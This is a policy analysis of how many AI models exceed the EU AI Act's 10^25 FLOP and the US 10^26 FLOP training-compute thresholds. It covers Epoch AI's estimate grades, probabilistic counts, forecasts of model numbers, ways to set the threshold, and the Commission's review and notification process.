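| High-precision | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Low-precision | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| Speculative | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 33 | 9 | 8 |

The nine models close to the threshold are Inflection-2 and Inflection-2.5 (both 1.0 × 10^25), Aramco's model, Mistral Large and Pangu Ultra (all 1.1), GLM-4 (1.2), Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro (both 1.6) and Nemotron-4 (1.8). GPT-4, Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4 Turbo are just outside this group, at 2.1 or 2.2 × 10^25.

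The grades seem to match those in Epoch AI's database, with high-precision corresponding to "confident" and low-precision to "likely". Epoch AI treats the database grades' margins (factors of 3, 10 and about 30) as 90 per cent intervals. An estimate keeps the top grade if only utilisation is missing, since utilisation usually falls in a narrow range. It drops a grade if another detail, such as the number format, is ambiguous. Estimates based almost entirely on plausible ranges for hardware and training time are usually graded speculative. The documentation uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, but the mid-2025 list grades it low-precision.

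If the grades do correspond, only three of the 33 models have intervals entirely above 10^25 FLOP: Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Behemoth and Grok-3. Grok-2 misses because the lower end of its interval, a third of its 2.96 × 10^25 estimate, is slightly under the threshold. A low-precision estimate would have to exceed 10^26 to qualify, and a speculative one 3 × 10^26, but none does.

Epoch AI put some models on the second list because their intervals extended above the threshold. It made no matching list of models it believed were above the threshold but whose intervals extended below it. By the same test, that list would contain 30 of the 33, including the eight without a figure.

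A database grade used to sort closed models may not refer to training compute. It applies to the most uncertain of three values (training compute, parameter count and dataset size), counting only those that have an entry. Epoch AI's August 2026 index therefore labels Claude Fable 5 "confident" and GPT-5.5 "likely", although it gives no training compute for either.

### From an estimate to a probability

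Epoch AI does not publish the probability that a given model is above the threshold, but its error figures are enough to estimate it roughly. The seven estimates based on test scores are the best place to start, because that method's average error has been measured at a factor of 2.2.

The calculation assumes that the errors are log-normal. An estimate is then as likely to be twice too high as twice too low, and the logarithms of the errors follow the normal, bell-shaped curve. In a normal distribution the average deviation is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, written σ, so a factor of 2.2 gives

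σ = ln 2.2 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.99

probability of being above the threshold = Φ(ln(estimate ÷ threshold) ÷ σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than x standard deviations above the mean. For Claude 3 Opus, the estimate is 1.6 times the threshold and ln 1.6 is 0.47. Dividing by 0.99 gives 0.475, and Φ(0.475) is 68 per cent.

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Probability of being above 10^25 |
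|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 × 10^25 | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.2 × 10^25 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 91% |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 97% |

A model whose estimated compute equals the threshold has a 50 per cent chance of being above it. The chance is still 24 per cent when the estimate is half the threshold, and it reaches 95 per cent only when the estimate is about five times the threshold.

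These percentages depend only slightly on how one reads the factor of 2.2. It matches the simple average of the seven error factors in Epoch AI's test, and reading it as that average implies a slightly smaller σ of about 0.8. The probability would then be 72 per cent for Claude 3 Opus and 95 per cent for GPT-4o.

Bias in the estimates matters more. Five of the seven test estimates were too high, and the typical estimate was about 1.4 times the true value. Correcting for this would lower the probability of being above the threshold to 54 per cent for Claude 3 Opus and 84 per cent for GPT-4o. Seven results are too few to justify the correction, but they suggest that the probabilities in the table are somewhat too high.

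The formula also does not account for how rare large models are. The forecast *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reported about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10^26. Because models become rarer so quickly as compute increases, an estimate of 1.6 × 10^25 is more likely to belong to a smaller model that scored well than to a larger one that scored badly. If Claude 3 Opus were a random draw from such a population, it would have about a 25 per cent chance of being above the threshold.

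But Claude 3 Opus was the largest model in its series, its developer could afford a run of this size, and Epoch AI describes its compute as known to be similar to GPT-4's. This evidence raises the probability again, by an amount that can't be calculated exactly. About 70 per cent is a reasonable estimate, but it is a judgement supported by arithmetic and could easily be off by 15 points.

### Adding probabilities instead of counting best guesses

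Counting best guesses gives Claude 3 Opus the same weight as GPT-4.5. Adding up the probabilities instead gives the expected number of models above the threshold, which is 5.8 for the seven models in the table.

The same method works for the other models with a compute figure if σ is taken from the interval for each grade. The nine high-precision models contribute 7.3 to the count, the 14 low-precision ones 10.0 and the two speculative ones with figures 1.7, for a total of 19 out of 25. If the low-precision and speculative estimates were as accurate as Epoch AI's test of the benchmark method suggests, the total would rise only to 20, because most of the shortfall comes from the models nearest the threshold.

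Probabilities for the rest can only be guesses. If each of the eight models without a figure has an 80 per cent chance of being above the threshold, they add 6.4, which brings the main list to about 25. Epoch AI could not rule out the 22 models on the second list, so they count too. At 20 per cent each, they add 4.4, for a total of about 30. The total would match Epoch AI's 33 if the average probability on the second list were about 35 per cent. Epoch AI believed that the models on that list were below the threshold, so the average should not exceed 50 per cent, which caps the total at about 36.

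Models wrongly counted as above the threshold are therefore partly offset by models wrongly counted as below it, and 33 is a plausible total even though many individual entries are doubtful. The total is probably a little high, unless the models on the second list were closer to the threshold than "believed to be below" suggests.

Whether the errors are related affects the uncertainty around the expected total, but not the expected total itself. Epoch AI estimated the compute of all seven models in the table by comparing their scores with those of the same few reference models. If the true compute of all seven is half the estimate, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro both drop below the threshold. If it is a quarter, only GPT-4.5 remains above. The table compares two extreme cases, independent errors and a single error shared by all seven models.

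| Seven models estimated from test scores | Independent errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number above 10^25 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Standard deviation | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Chance that all seven are above | 27% | 68% |
| Chance that at most one is above | Below 0.01% | 9% |

Some of the errors are independent because the models come from four developers with different methods. But all four may have trained their models more efficiently than the reference models were trained, which would skew the estimates in the same direction. Other estimates share errors because they rely on the GPT-4 figure. A range for the total that treated every error as independent would therefore be too narrow.

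### Inflection-2.5

Inflection AI claimed that Inflection-2.5 took 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP and below the threshold. Epoch AI raised the estimate to 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP to match the older, weaker Inflection-2, and put the model on the main list.

If Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4 is the only source of uncertainty, Inflection-2.5's original estimate gives it roughly a one-in-three chance of being above the threshold, which would have put it on the second list. The case for raising the estimate is weak, because a model can perform better without using more compute, as Phi-4's scores show. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-1.5, 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, was higher than Inflection-2.5's original estimate, but Grok-1.5 did not make the main list.

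Epoch AI counts models trained with "at least" 10^25 FLOP, while the AI Act's presumption requires more than 10^25. Both Inflection models are listed at exactly 10^25 FLOP, so they meet Epoch AI's rule but not the Act's. Inflection AI gave a round number for Inflection-2, so that model's true total could be on either side of the threshold.

Knowing how the company made the newer model could settle its classification. If the company continued training Inflection-2, the Commission would count the compute for both stages, and almost any further training would put the total over 10^25. If it started from scratch with 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, the total depends on a figure that OpenAI has never published.

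### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated range, 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, covers almost exactly the gap between the European and American thresholds. Taken at face value, the range puts the model above the European threshold but not above the American one, as does Epoch AI's single estimate of 3.4 × 10^25.

Epoch AI does not say how much confidence the range represents. If it is a 90 per cent interval, the model has a 97 per cent chance of being above the European threshold and a 5 per cent chance of being above the American one. But the model's grade is low-precision, which allows a factor of ten in either direction. With that wider interval, the chances are 81 and 22 per cent. This changes little for the European count, but for the American count, a regulator could ignore the model at 5 per cent and would have reason to ask about it at 22 per cent.

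Both ends of the range depend on what Anthropic meant by "a few tens of millions of dollars". The low end assumed a cost of $30 million. With the other assumptions unchanged, a cost of $25 million would give 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold. At the high end, $90 million spent on cheap and efficient computing would give about 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP, above the American threshold. Neither figure is the most natural reading of the phrase, but a developer speaking loosely in an interview could have meant either.

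### GPT-5

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after Epoch AI had compiled its two lists. The August 2026 index lists it at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, with a speculative grade. That is well above the European threshold of 10^25 and two thirds of the American threshold of 10^26. Taken literally, the grade implies an 82 per cent chance that GPT-5 is above the European threshold and a 42 per cent chance that it is above the American one.

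The best public argument that GPT-5 used relatively little compute is in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until 2024, most language models took about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Reasoning techniques then made extra post-training so effective that a developer could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, $2 million of the new post-training on top of $20 million of pre-training matches a model that took $200 million to pre-train. OpenAI was under competitive pressure and short of time, so it probably did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model instead of applying the new methods to one the size of GPT-4.5.

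This argument is less useful for the American threshold than it first appears. Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, but it has raised its estimate for GPT-4.5. The mid-2025 list gave 6.4 × 10^25, based on test scores, while the 2026 index gives 3.8 × 10^26, which fits the hardware evidence from OpenAI's Arizona cluster much better. GPT-5 could therefore have used less compute than GPT-4.5 and still be well above the threshold of 10^26. If the new figure is exactly right and GPT-5 used less, the chance that GPT-5 is above the threshold falls from 42 to about 28 per cent.

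Much of the remaining uncertainty is about reinforcement learning. Suppose OpenAI pre-trained GPT-5 with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as the estimate for GPT-4o. Post-training would have to use about three quarters as much compute as pre-training to bring the total to 6.6 × 10^25, and about 1.6 times as much to reach 10^26. Epoch AI cites one estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that pace, a developer whose post-training used 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training in September 2024 would have matched pre-training by May 2025, three months before GPT-5's release, and passed 1.6 times by June. Epoch AI thinks that limited data, experiments and time held OpenAI back, but it has no direct evidence of how much the company scaled up post-training.

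Whether a model is above a threshold could also depend on what counts as training compute. Epoch AI counts only the final training run, and it thinks total development compute, including experiments, was probably higher for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. The Commission's guidelines also exclude most experiments. Epoch AI also asks whether a model trained on data from a larger model should inherit the larger model's training compute. If it should, and GPT-5 was trained on GPT-4.5's outputs, GPT-5 would be far above 10^26. The guidelines do not count the larger model's training compute.

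### A single cut-off, a range or an uncertain class

A single cut-off has practical advantages. A law treats each model as either covered or not, so a list that does the same is easy to compare with it. The rule is also easy to apply consistently every year, and if its bias is steady, the count still shows how fast the number of models grows. Assigning probabilities instead requires a model of the estimation errors, and the only test of the benchmark method provides only seven results.

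The cut-off produces arbitrary results for models close to it. The 2026 index lists Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 9.7 × 10^24, both graded "likely". Their chances of being above the threshold are about 53 and 49 per cent, but only Mistral Large is counted. Epoch AI also records fine-tuning compute separately from training compute. If the DeepSeek figure leaves out later training, an extra 3 or 4 per cent would put the model over the European threshold, and DeepSeek used far more than that for R1.

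A count can also stay the same while the models in it change. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had two models above 10^26, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. The 2026 index has no compute figure for Claude Opus 4, but GPT-4.5 is now above the line, so counting the models on the old list would again give two. The index also lacks figures for five other models that had one in 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Epoch AI may not have withdrawn these estimates. Four of the five were based on test scores, and Epoch AI advises against comparing such estimates with test scores, which readers would be encouraged to do if the index included them.

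The number of models that qualify depends heavily on how much certainty the rule requires.

| Rule for counting a model as above 10^25 FLOP | Models on the main list that qualify |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's best judgement | 33 |
| It has a compute figure | 25 |
| Its figure is more than twice the threshold | 16 |
| Its figure is more than three times the threshold | 11 |
| The whole interval for its grade is above the threshold | 3 |

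Epoch AI uses more than one of these rules. Its May 2025 forecast of model numbers uses data only from notable models whose training compute it can estimate. This excludes models like o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have no compute estimate but are still on the list of 33.

A range would reflect the uncertainty better than any single row of the table, but the simplest one is too wide to be much use. It runs from 3, the number of models whose intervals are entirely above the threshold, to 55, the number on the two lists together. Adding up each model's probability of being above the threshold gives a narrower range for the expected total, about 25 to 36, before allowing for shared errors. This range can help a regulator decide how many staff to hire, but not which companies to contact. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* points out that governments that underestimate the number of covered models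 may not build enough capacity to enforce their rules.

An "uncertain" class helps with that, and it has precedents. Rahman and colleagues kept a separate table of unconfirmed models in 2024. The dataset description on DataHub includes an upper-bound estimate of training compute and a yes-or-no field for models "possibly over 1e23 FLOP". Such a field would be more useful at 10^25 and 10^26, where the legal duties begin.

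If the class of models close to the threshold included every model whose interval contains the threshold, it would cover 30 of the 33 and give the reader little information. A narrower rule would work better. It would count a model as clearly above the threshold if its figure is more than three times the threshold, and as probably above if its figure is lower or missing. The main list would then split into 11 clear cases and 22 probable ones, alongside the 22 models that Epoch AI already considers probably below.

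These edges are cut-offs too, so a model can still fall just on the wrong side of one. But a mistake there moves a model from "clear" to "probable", while a mistake at a single cut-off moves it from covered to not covered. In mid-2025, a single cut-off at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP left out GPT-4.5, which was estimated at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A class for everything within a factor of three of the threshold would have marked GPT-4.5 as uncertain a year before Epoch AI's index put it at almost four times the threshold.

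## How many models are above the thresholds, and how fast the number grows

The total of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP still dates from mid-2025, and the main page of Epoch AI's database gives no total for either threshold. Tracking the number over time therefore requires combining several counts, which do not all cover the same set of models.

### The totals so far

In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 (March 2023) was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, and Grok-3 (February 2025) was the first above 10^26. Several of the totals in the table come from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, an April 2025 forecast by Iyngkarran Kumar of the University of Edinburgh and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

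| Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 0 | 0 | "Notable" models with a compute figure |
| End of 2023 | 4 | 0 | "Notable" models with a compute figure |
| End of 2024 | 24 | 0 | Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 |
| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 | Epoch AI's list |
| Mid-2025 | 33 | 2 | Epoch AI's list |
| August 2026 | At least 35 | At least 3 | Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, updated with later figures for individual models |

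A model is "notable" in Epoch AI's database if it advanced the state of the art, has over 1,000 citations or a million monthly users, cost more than $1 million to develop, or matters historically. Four models on the mid-2025 list also date from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra), so the change of data set does not explain the sixfold rise in 2024. Growth then slowed to nine more models in about half a year, a pace at which the total would nearly double in a year.

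The last row is a minimum because it leaves out newer closed models that have no published estimate. It adds GPT-5 and Grok 4, which came out after Epoch AI compiled its list and have published estimates above 10^25. The three models above 10^26 are Grok-3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, and Claude Opus 4 would be a fourth if Epoch AI's speculative 2025 estimate still holds.

The two models above 10^26 in April 2025 cannot be the same two as in mid-2025, because the later pair includes Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released only in May. With numbers this small, one revised estimate can change the total by a third or a half, so the 10^26 column is still weak evidence of how fast the number grows.

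Trade reports can make the growth look much faster than it was. In April 2026 Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy's news site, attributed to Epoch AI a count of 12 notable models above 10^25 FLOP. In *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) the same site reported more than 30 and announced in the headline that the number had more than doubled. Neither figure belongs in the series, because Epoch AI's own list had 33 models a year earlier, so the two reports almost certainly counted different sets. The notability filter alone would not explain the gap, since a 10^25 FLOP run costs well over $1 million, enough to count as notable. The lower figure may cover only models with a firm compute estimate, which would remove most closed ones.

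### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI's forecast of May 2025 first projects the size of the largest training run in each year. It multiplies the money spent on the computing cluster by the operations per second that a dollar buys and by the length of the run. It starts from a cluster costing about $3 billion, a price of $24,000 to $48,000 per H100 with its share of servers and networking, and a run of 100 days. At $36,000 per chip and 50 per cent utilisation in 16-bit format, those values give about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, not far below the estimate for Grok-3.

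Each factor then grows at its historical rate. Spending has roughly tripled each year, while operations per dollar have grown by about 30 per cent annually and run length by about 13 per cent. Together, these rates multiply the compute of the largest run by about 4.4 a year, close to the long-term trend of 4.6.

Epoch AI then estimated how models are distributed below the largest run. It expressed the training compute of each notable model from 2010 to 2024 as a fraction of the largest run at the time, which put a few models near the top and many far below it. It adjusted this distribution to fit its projection of how many models will use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. Finally, it drew as many models from the distribution as it expected developers to publish in the projected year, and counted those above each threshold.

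Three of the inputs vary between scenarios.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models published in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
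| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch AI first assumed larger clusters for 2030, costing about $300 billion in the median scenario and $2 trillion in the aggressive one. It lowered both figures after adding up the electricity that all the projected training runs would need. The median scenario now requires about 50 gigawatts for training, and the aggressive one still requires about 700. Most projections put the world's total AI power demand in 2030 at around 100 gigawatts, so the figure of 528 is better read as an upper limit than as a likely outcome.

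The number of models near the frontier has the strongest effect on the results at first. By 2030 it hardly matters, because the frontier will be far above 10^26 and the total number of models published matters more. Errors in the 2027 and 2030 forecasts would therefore probably have different causes.

### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning start from the total computing available for AI and divide it up by use. They assume this total grows 4.1-fold a year. That figure is an average of a detailed outside forecast (3.4) and the historical growth of training compute (6.3), with the forecast given three times as much weight. They assign 40 per cent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to serving customers and to experiments.

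They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, by their data, developers used about 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP on notable models, including 5 × 10^25 on the largest, Gemini Ultra. Models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra took 90 per cent of the total, and the next tenfold band down took 8.6 per cent. The pattern was similar in earlier years, so they give each band roughly ten times as much compute as the band below it, then draw random models from each band until its compute runs out.

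The largest model's share of all training compute is the most troublesome input. Historically it has ranged from about 10 to 50 per cent, apart from one outlier. If the largest model uses half of all training compute, at most two developers can train at that scale, but if it uses 5 per cent, up to 20 can. Kumar and Manning let the share vary from 5 to 50 per cent and favoured lower values for future years because they expected more companies to reach the frontier.

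The table compares their results with the median scenario from Epoch AI. The ranges are 90 per cent intervals.

| End of year | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | About 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | – |
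| 2029 | – | – | 235 |

The forecasts are close until the end of 2026 and then diverge, partly because Kumar and Manning assume the share of compute going to training falls in 2027. Their early agreement is weak evidence for either, since both extrapolate from Epoch AI's database of notable models.

Epoch AI tested its approach by fitting the trend to data up to 2022 and predicting the number of new models in 2024. Across four thresholds, it missed by five models on average. Starting from 2019, the average miss was 8.5 models. Kumar and Manning report that their 90 per cent intervals contained every observed count from 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted their model to data from 2017 to 2023, so this was not a test on unseen data. Some intervals were also very wide, such as 36 to 128 for models above 10^23 in 2023, when the observed count was 54.

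### How the forecasts compare with 2026

Both forecasts probably undercount, because they include only notable models with a compute estimate and count each training run once, no matter how many versions follow. In 2023, Epoch AI's data had 70 notable base models but compute figures for only 44. More models are missed at compute levels further below the frontier. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP. Of these, 156 were notable, and only 84 of the notable ones had a specific compute estimate. Epoch AI warned that its projections could be four times too low for thresholds two or three orders of magnitude below the largest run.

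The European threshold of 10^25 is moving into that region. Epoch AI put the largest known run at about 5 × 10^26 in July 2026, 50 times that threshold. The cost criterion should keep most models of this size in the notable set, so missing compute figures are probably a larger source of error than missing models.

Some errors make the count higher than the number of models a regulator has to deal with. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU would not regulate models offered only elsewhere, such as in China, and that it is unclear whether video generators count as general-purpose models. Three of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list are video generators. Companies might also keep models off the European market because of the rules.

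The public record looks consistent with the 10^25 forecast. If developers had kept adding nine models every half-year, as in early 2025, the total would have been about 42 at the end of 2025 and would reach 60 at the end of 2026. Both numbers are inside Kumar and Manning's intervals but below their medians.

The forecasts match the count less well at 10^26. Three or four models have published estimates above that threshold, all released in 2025. That count is at the bottom of the range Kumar and Manning gave for the end of that year, and both forecasts showed it rising in 2026. Some of the shortfall reflects fewer large training runs than forecast, rather than missing estimates. Transformer describes how GPT-4.5's disappointing reception fed doubts about scaling up pre-training, and OpenAI probably made GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Hardware was not the obstacle, since Lee estimated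 in December 2025 that one Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month, enough for nearly five runs of 10^26.

The rest of the shortfall comes from missing data. If five leading closed models without a figure from Epoch AI (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos) each had their own training run above 10^26, the total would be eight or nine. Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2026 is 24, so reaching it would still take many more runs of this size, from smaller developers or from models released alongside the flagships. On this evidence the 10^26 forecasts for 2026 look somewhat high, but it is unclear by how much without estimates for the newest models.

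The missing figures also affect what the forecasts mean. Epoch AI tried to predict how many models would appear in a dataset like its own. If developers disclose less each year, the dataset's count can fall below the forecast even while the true number of large models grows as predicted.

### Why a fixed threshold catches ever more models

In 2023 the European threshold was a fifth of the compute used in the largest training run, and a handful of models were above it. The compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the threshold has not changed.

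In Kumar and Manning's pattern, each tenfold band of model sizes uses about a tenth of the total compute of the band above, but each model in it also needs only about a tenth as much. Each band therefore gains a similar number of new models every year, about 15 in their forecast. At recent rates, the largest training run grows tenfold in about a year and a half, which adds another band of about 15 new models a year above the threshold. The number of new models above the threshold rises steadily from year to year, and the running total rises faster still, though by a shrinking percentage. Their median total for 10^25 grows by 96 per cent in 2025 and by 41 per cent in 2028.

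Falling costs also add to the growth in the number of models above the thresholds. If a dollar buys 30 per cent more computation each year, the price of a 10^25 FLOP training run halves in a little over two and a half years.

An older threshold, 10^23 FLOP, has already gone through these stages. Epoch AI counted only two models above it in 2017 and five by 2020, when GPT-3 was a leading model. The count reached 32 by 2022 and 127 by October 2024, with another 94 that it could not confirm. Companies now routinely release models of that size.

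As time passes, a fixed threshold starts to cover models that are less and less like the ones lawmakers had in mind, while efficient newer models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro can stay just below it.

### Raising the threshold, or tying it to the frontier

The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 because they think 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They suggest using the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing it twice a year.

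Kumar and Manning's forecast allows a comparison between fixed thresholds and a relative threshold, which covers any model within a set distance of the largest run to date. The figures are medians for the number of new models each year. For the fixed thresholds, they are approximate because they are differences between the yearly totals.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
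| 10^25 FLOP | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| A tenth of the largest run | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |
| About a third of the largest run | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

Raising the threshold to 10^26 delays growth in the count by about two years, since about as many new models are above 10^26 in 2027 as were above 10^25 in 2025. If the aim is to cover the top 10 to 20 models, the higher threshold works well in 2026 but is too low in 2027, so Erben and colleagues' twice-yearly reviews matter as much as the threshold they propose.

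The main drawback of a higher threshold is that it excludes capable models made with less compute. Epoch AI cites estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 every year. To keep covering models as capable as a 10^25 model from 2023, a regulator would have had to lower the threshold to between 1.7 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^22 by 2026. Erben and colleagues accept that algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the threshold, but they weigh it against the regulator's limited capacity and the possibility that society adapts, making once-dangerous capabilities less dangerous.

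Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. A regulator that wants to see new capabilities early needs to cover only the few models at the frontier, and should raise it. One that worries about a particular capability, such as help with cyberattacks, has to lower it to cover models that reach that capability with less compute. The AI Act is closer to the first approach, because it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which limits the damage from setting it too high, provided that someone notices the model.

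A relative threshold would keep the workload steady at a median of about 15 models a year, although the 90 per cent interval for 2028 runs from 7 to 35. Kumar and Manning suggest fixing the reference run at the start of, say, each three-month period, so that developers know the threshold before they train. Otherwise, a competitor's run could change whether a company's planned model is covered.

Setting a threshold at a tenth of the largest training run requires knowing how large that run is. With Grok 4 as the reference, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and GPT-5, at an estimated 6.6 × 10^25, would be covered. If the unconfirmed estimate for Mythos is right, the threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^26 and GPT-5 would be exempt. The Commission could use the figures that providers report to it, but then the public might not be able to check the threshold. Erben and colleagues also suggest following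 the growth trend of frontier models, which depends less on any single figure. Such a threshold could rise faster than the models themselves. Fivefold growth in the year after Grok 4 would put it at 2.5 × 10^26 in July 2026, higher than the published estimates for all but three models.

Erben and colleagues treat the top 10 to 20 as a guide for setting the threshold, which avoids two problems with a literal ranking. A ranking would require comparable figures for every candidate, and a model would drop out once enough larger ones appeared, even if it had become no safer.

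Regulators could also leave the threshold alone. Kumar and Manning mention making the duties lighter for less risky models while hiring more staff. Lighter duties would be awkward in the EU, because the same basic duties apply to every model with systemic risk. The Commission would instead have to vary how closely it checks compliance.

### The Commission's review of the 10^25 threshold

Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, which can amend non-essential parts of a law without new legislation. Before the duties applied, a French government paper requested an update by 2 August 2025, according to Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*, a report for the regulatory news service MLex. The following month, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Inside the EU's headache to designate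 AI models 'with systemic risk'* that reinforcement learning and more efficient use of compute were undermining the criterion, and that a search for alternatives had begun.

The law firm Pinsent Masons' 2025 analysis, *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier acknowledging both problems. He said that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown that a developer could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. He also said that the threshold should change over time and that benchmarks and other indicators should supplement it. The firm observed that the first point is a reason to raise the threshold and the second is a reason to lower it.

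Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that by July 2025 France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. France has a clear interest, because the French company Mistral is the only EU company on Epoch AI's list and both its models are below 10^26. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of EU digital rules.

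The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, did not change the EU AI Act's compute threshold. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained to Euronews (2025) that the package had missed a chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold". The final version, in force since 27 July 2026, mainly postponed the duties for high-risk systems and left the Act's core requirements unchanged, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

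An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). If those are the criteria for designating models below the threshold, this order is unfortunate, because the Commission would rely on them more if it raised the threshold. The note did not settle whether the lower-priority items would wait beyond 2026.

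Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that as of April the European Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. He wrote that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months, which fits Kumar and Manning's median of 32 new models in 2026. In May, the Commission's website described the threshold as under review.

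Some advocates care more about how the Commission uses its powers than about how many models are above the threshold. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind an open letter calling for firm enforcement, told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that regulators should focus on the few providers with the most capable models. The Commission can do that under any threshold, but it would still receive notifications from every other provider with a model above it.

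As of 7 October 2026, the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP, so a company planning a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP had to notify the Commission, even if a later delegated act might exempt the model before it reached the market.

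## Whether outside estimates can replace developers' own reports

A company planning a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP knows its total before the run begins, and EU law requires it to report that total to the Commission. An outsider can usually make only a rougher estimate, months later. But the Commission needs compute figures for several purposes, from deciding which companies to contact to imposing a fine, and some require much less accuracy than others.

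### From notification to fine

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after its model meets the threshold or after it learns that the model will do so. Companies plan large training runs in detail, so for most large models they learn this before the model meets the threshold. Erben and colleagues describe how a company's estimate of its own total improves. Three to twelve months before training, the company is planning its hardware and knows little more than an upper limit. Experiments two to six weeks before the start give it a tested estimate. In the last days or weeks, it commits the chips and fixes the configuration. Erben and colleagues think the duty to notify should begin then, when the company is confident of its total but has not yet used most of the compute.

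They recommend that the notification state the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, the shortest and longest planned training times, and the estimation method. These are the inputs to the hardware formula, and outsiders usually have to guess at least one of them for closed models.

A provider may argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission rejects the argument if the provider does not support it well enough. Because the argument concerns the model's characteristics rather than its compute, an outside compute estimate is of little use to either side. Erben and colleagues expect the argument to be hard to make before training, when there is no model to test, though a provider could compare its design with existing models.

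If the Commission becomes aware of a model with systemic risk that the provider has not notified it about, it may designate the model as one with systemic risk. It may also designate models on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the enforcers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Article 90 allows the panel to raise an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk.

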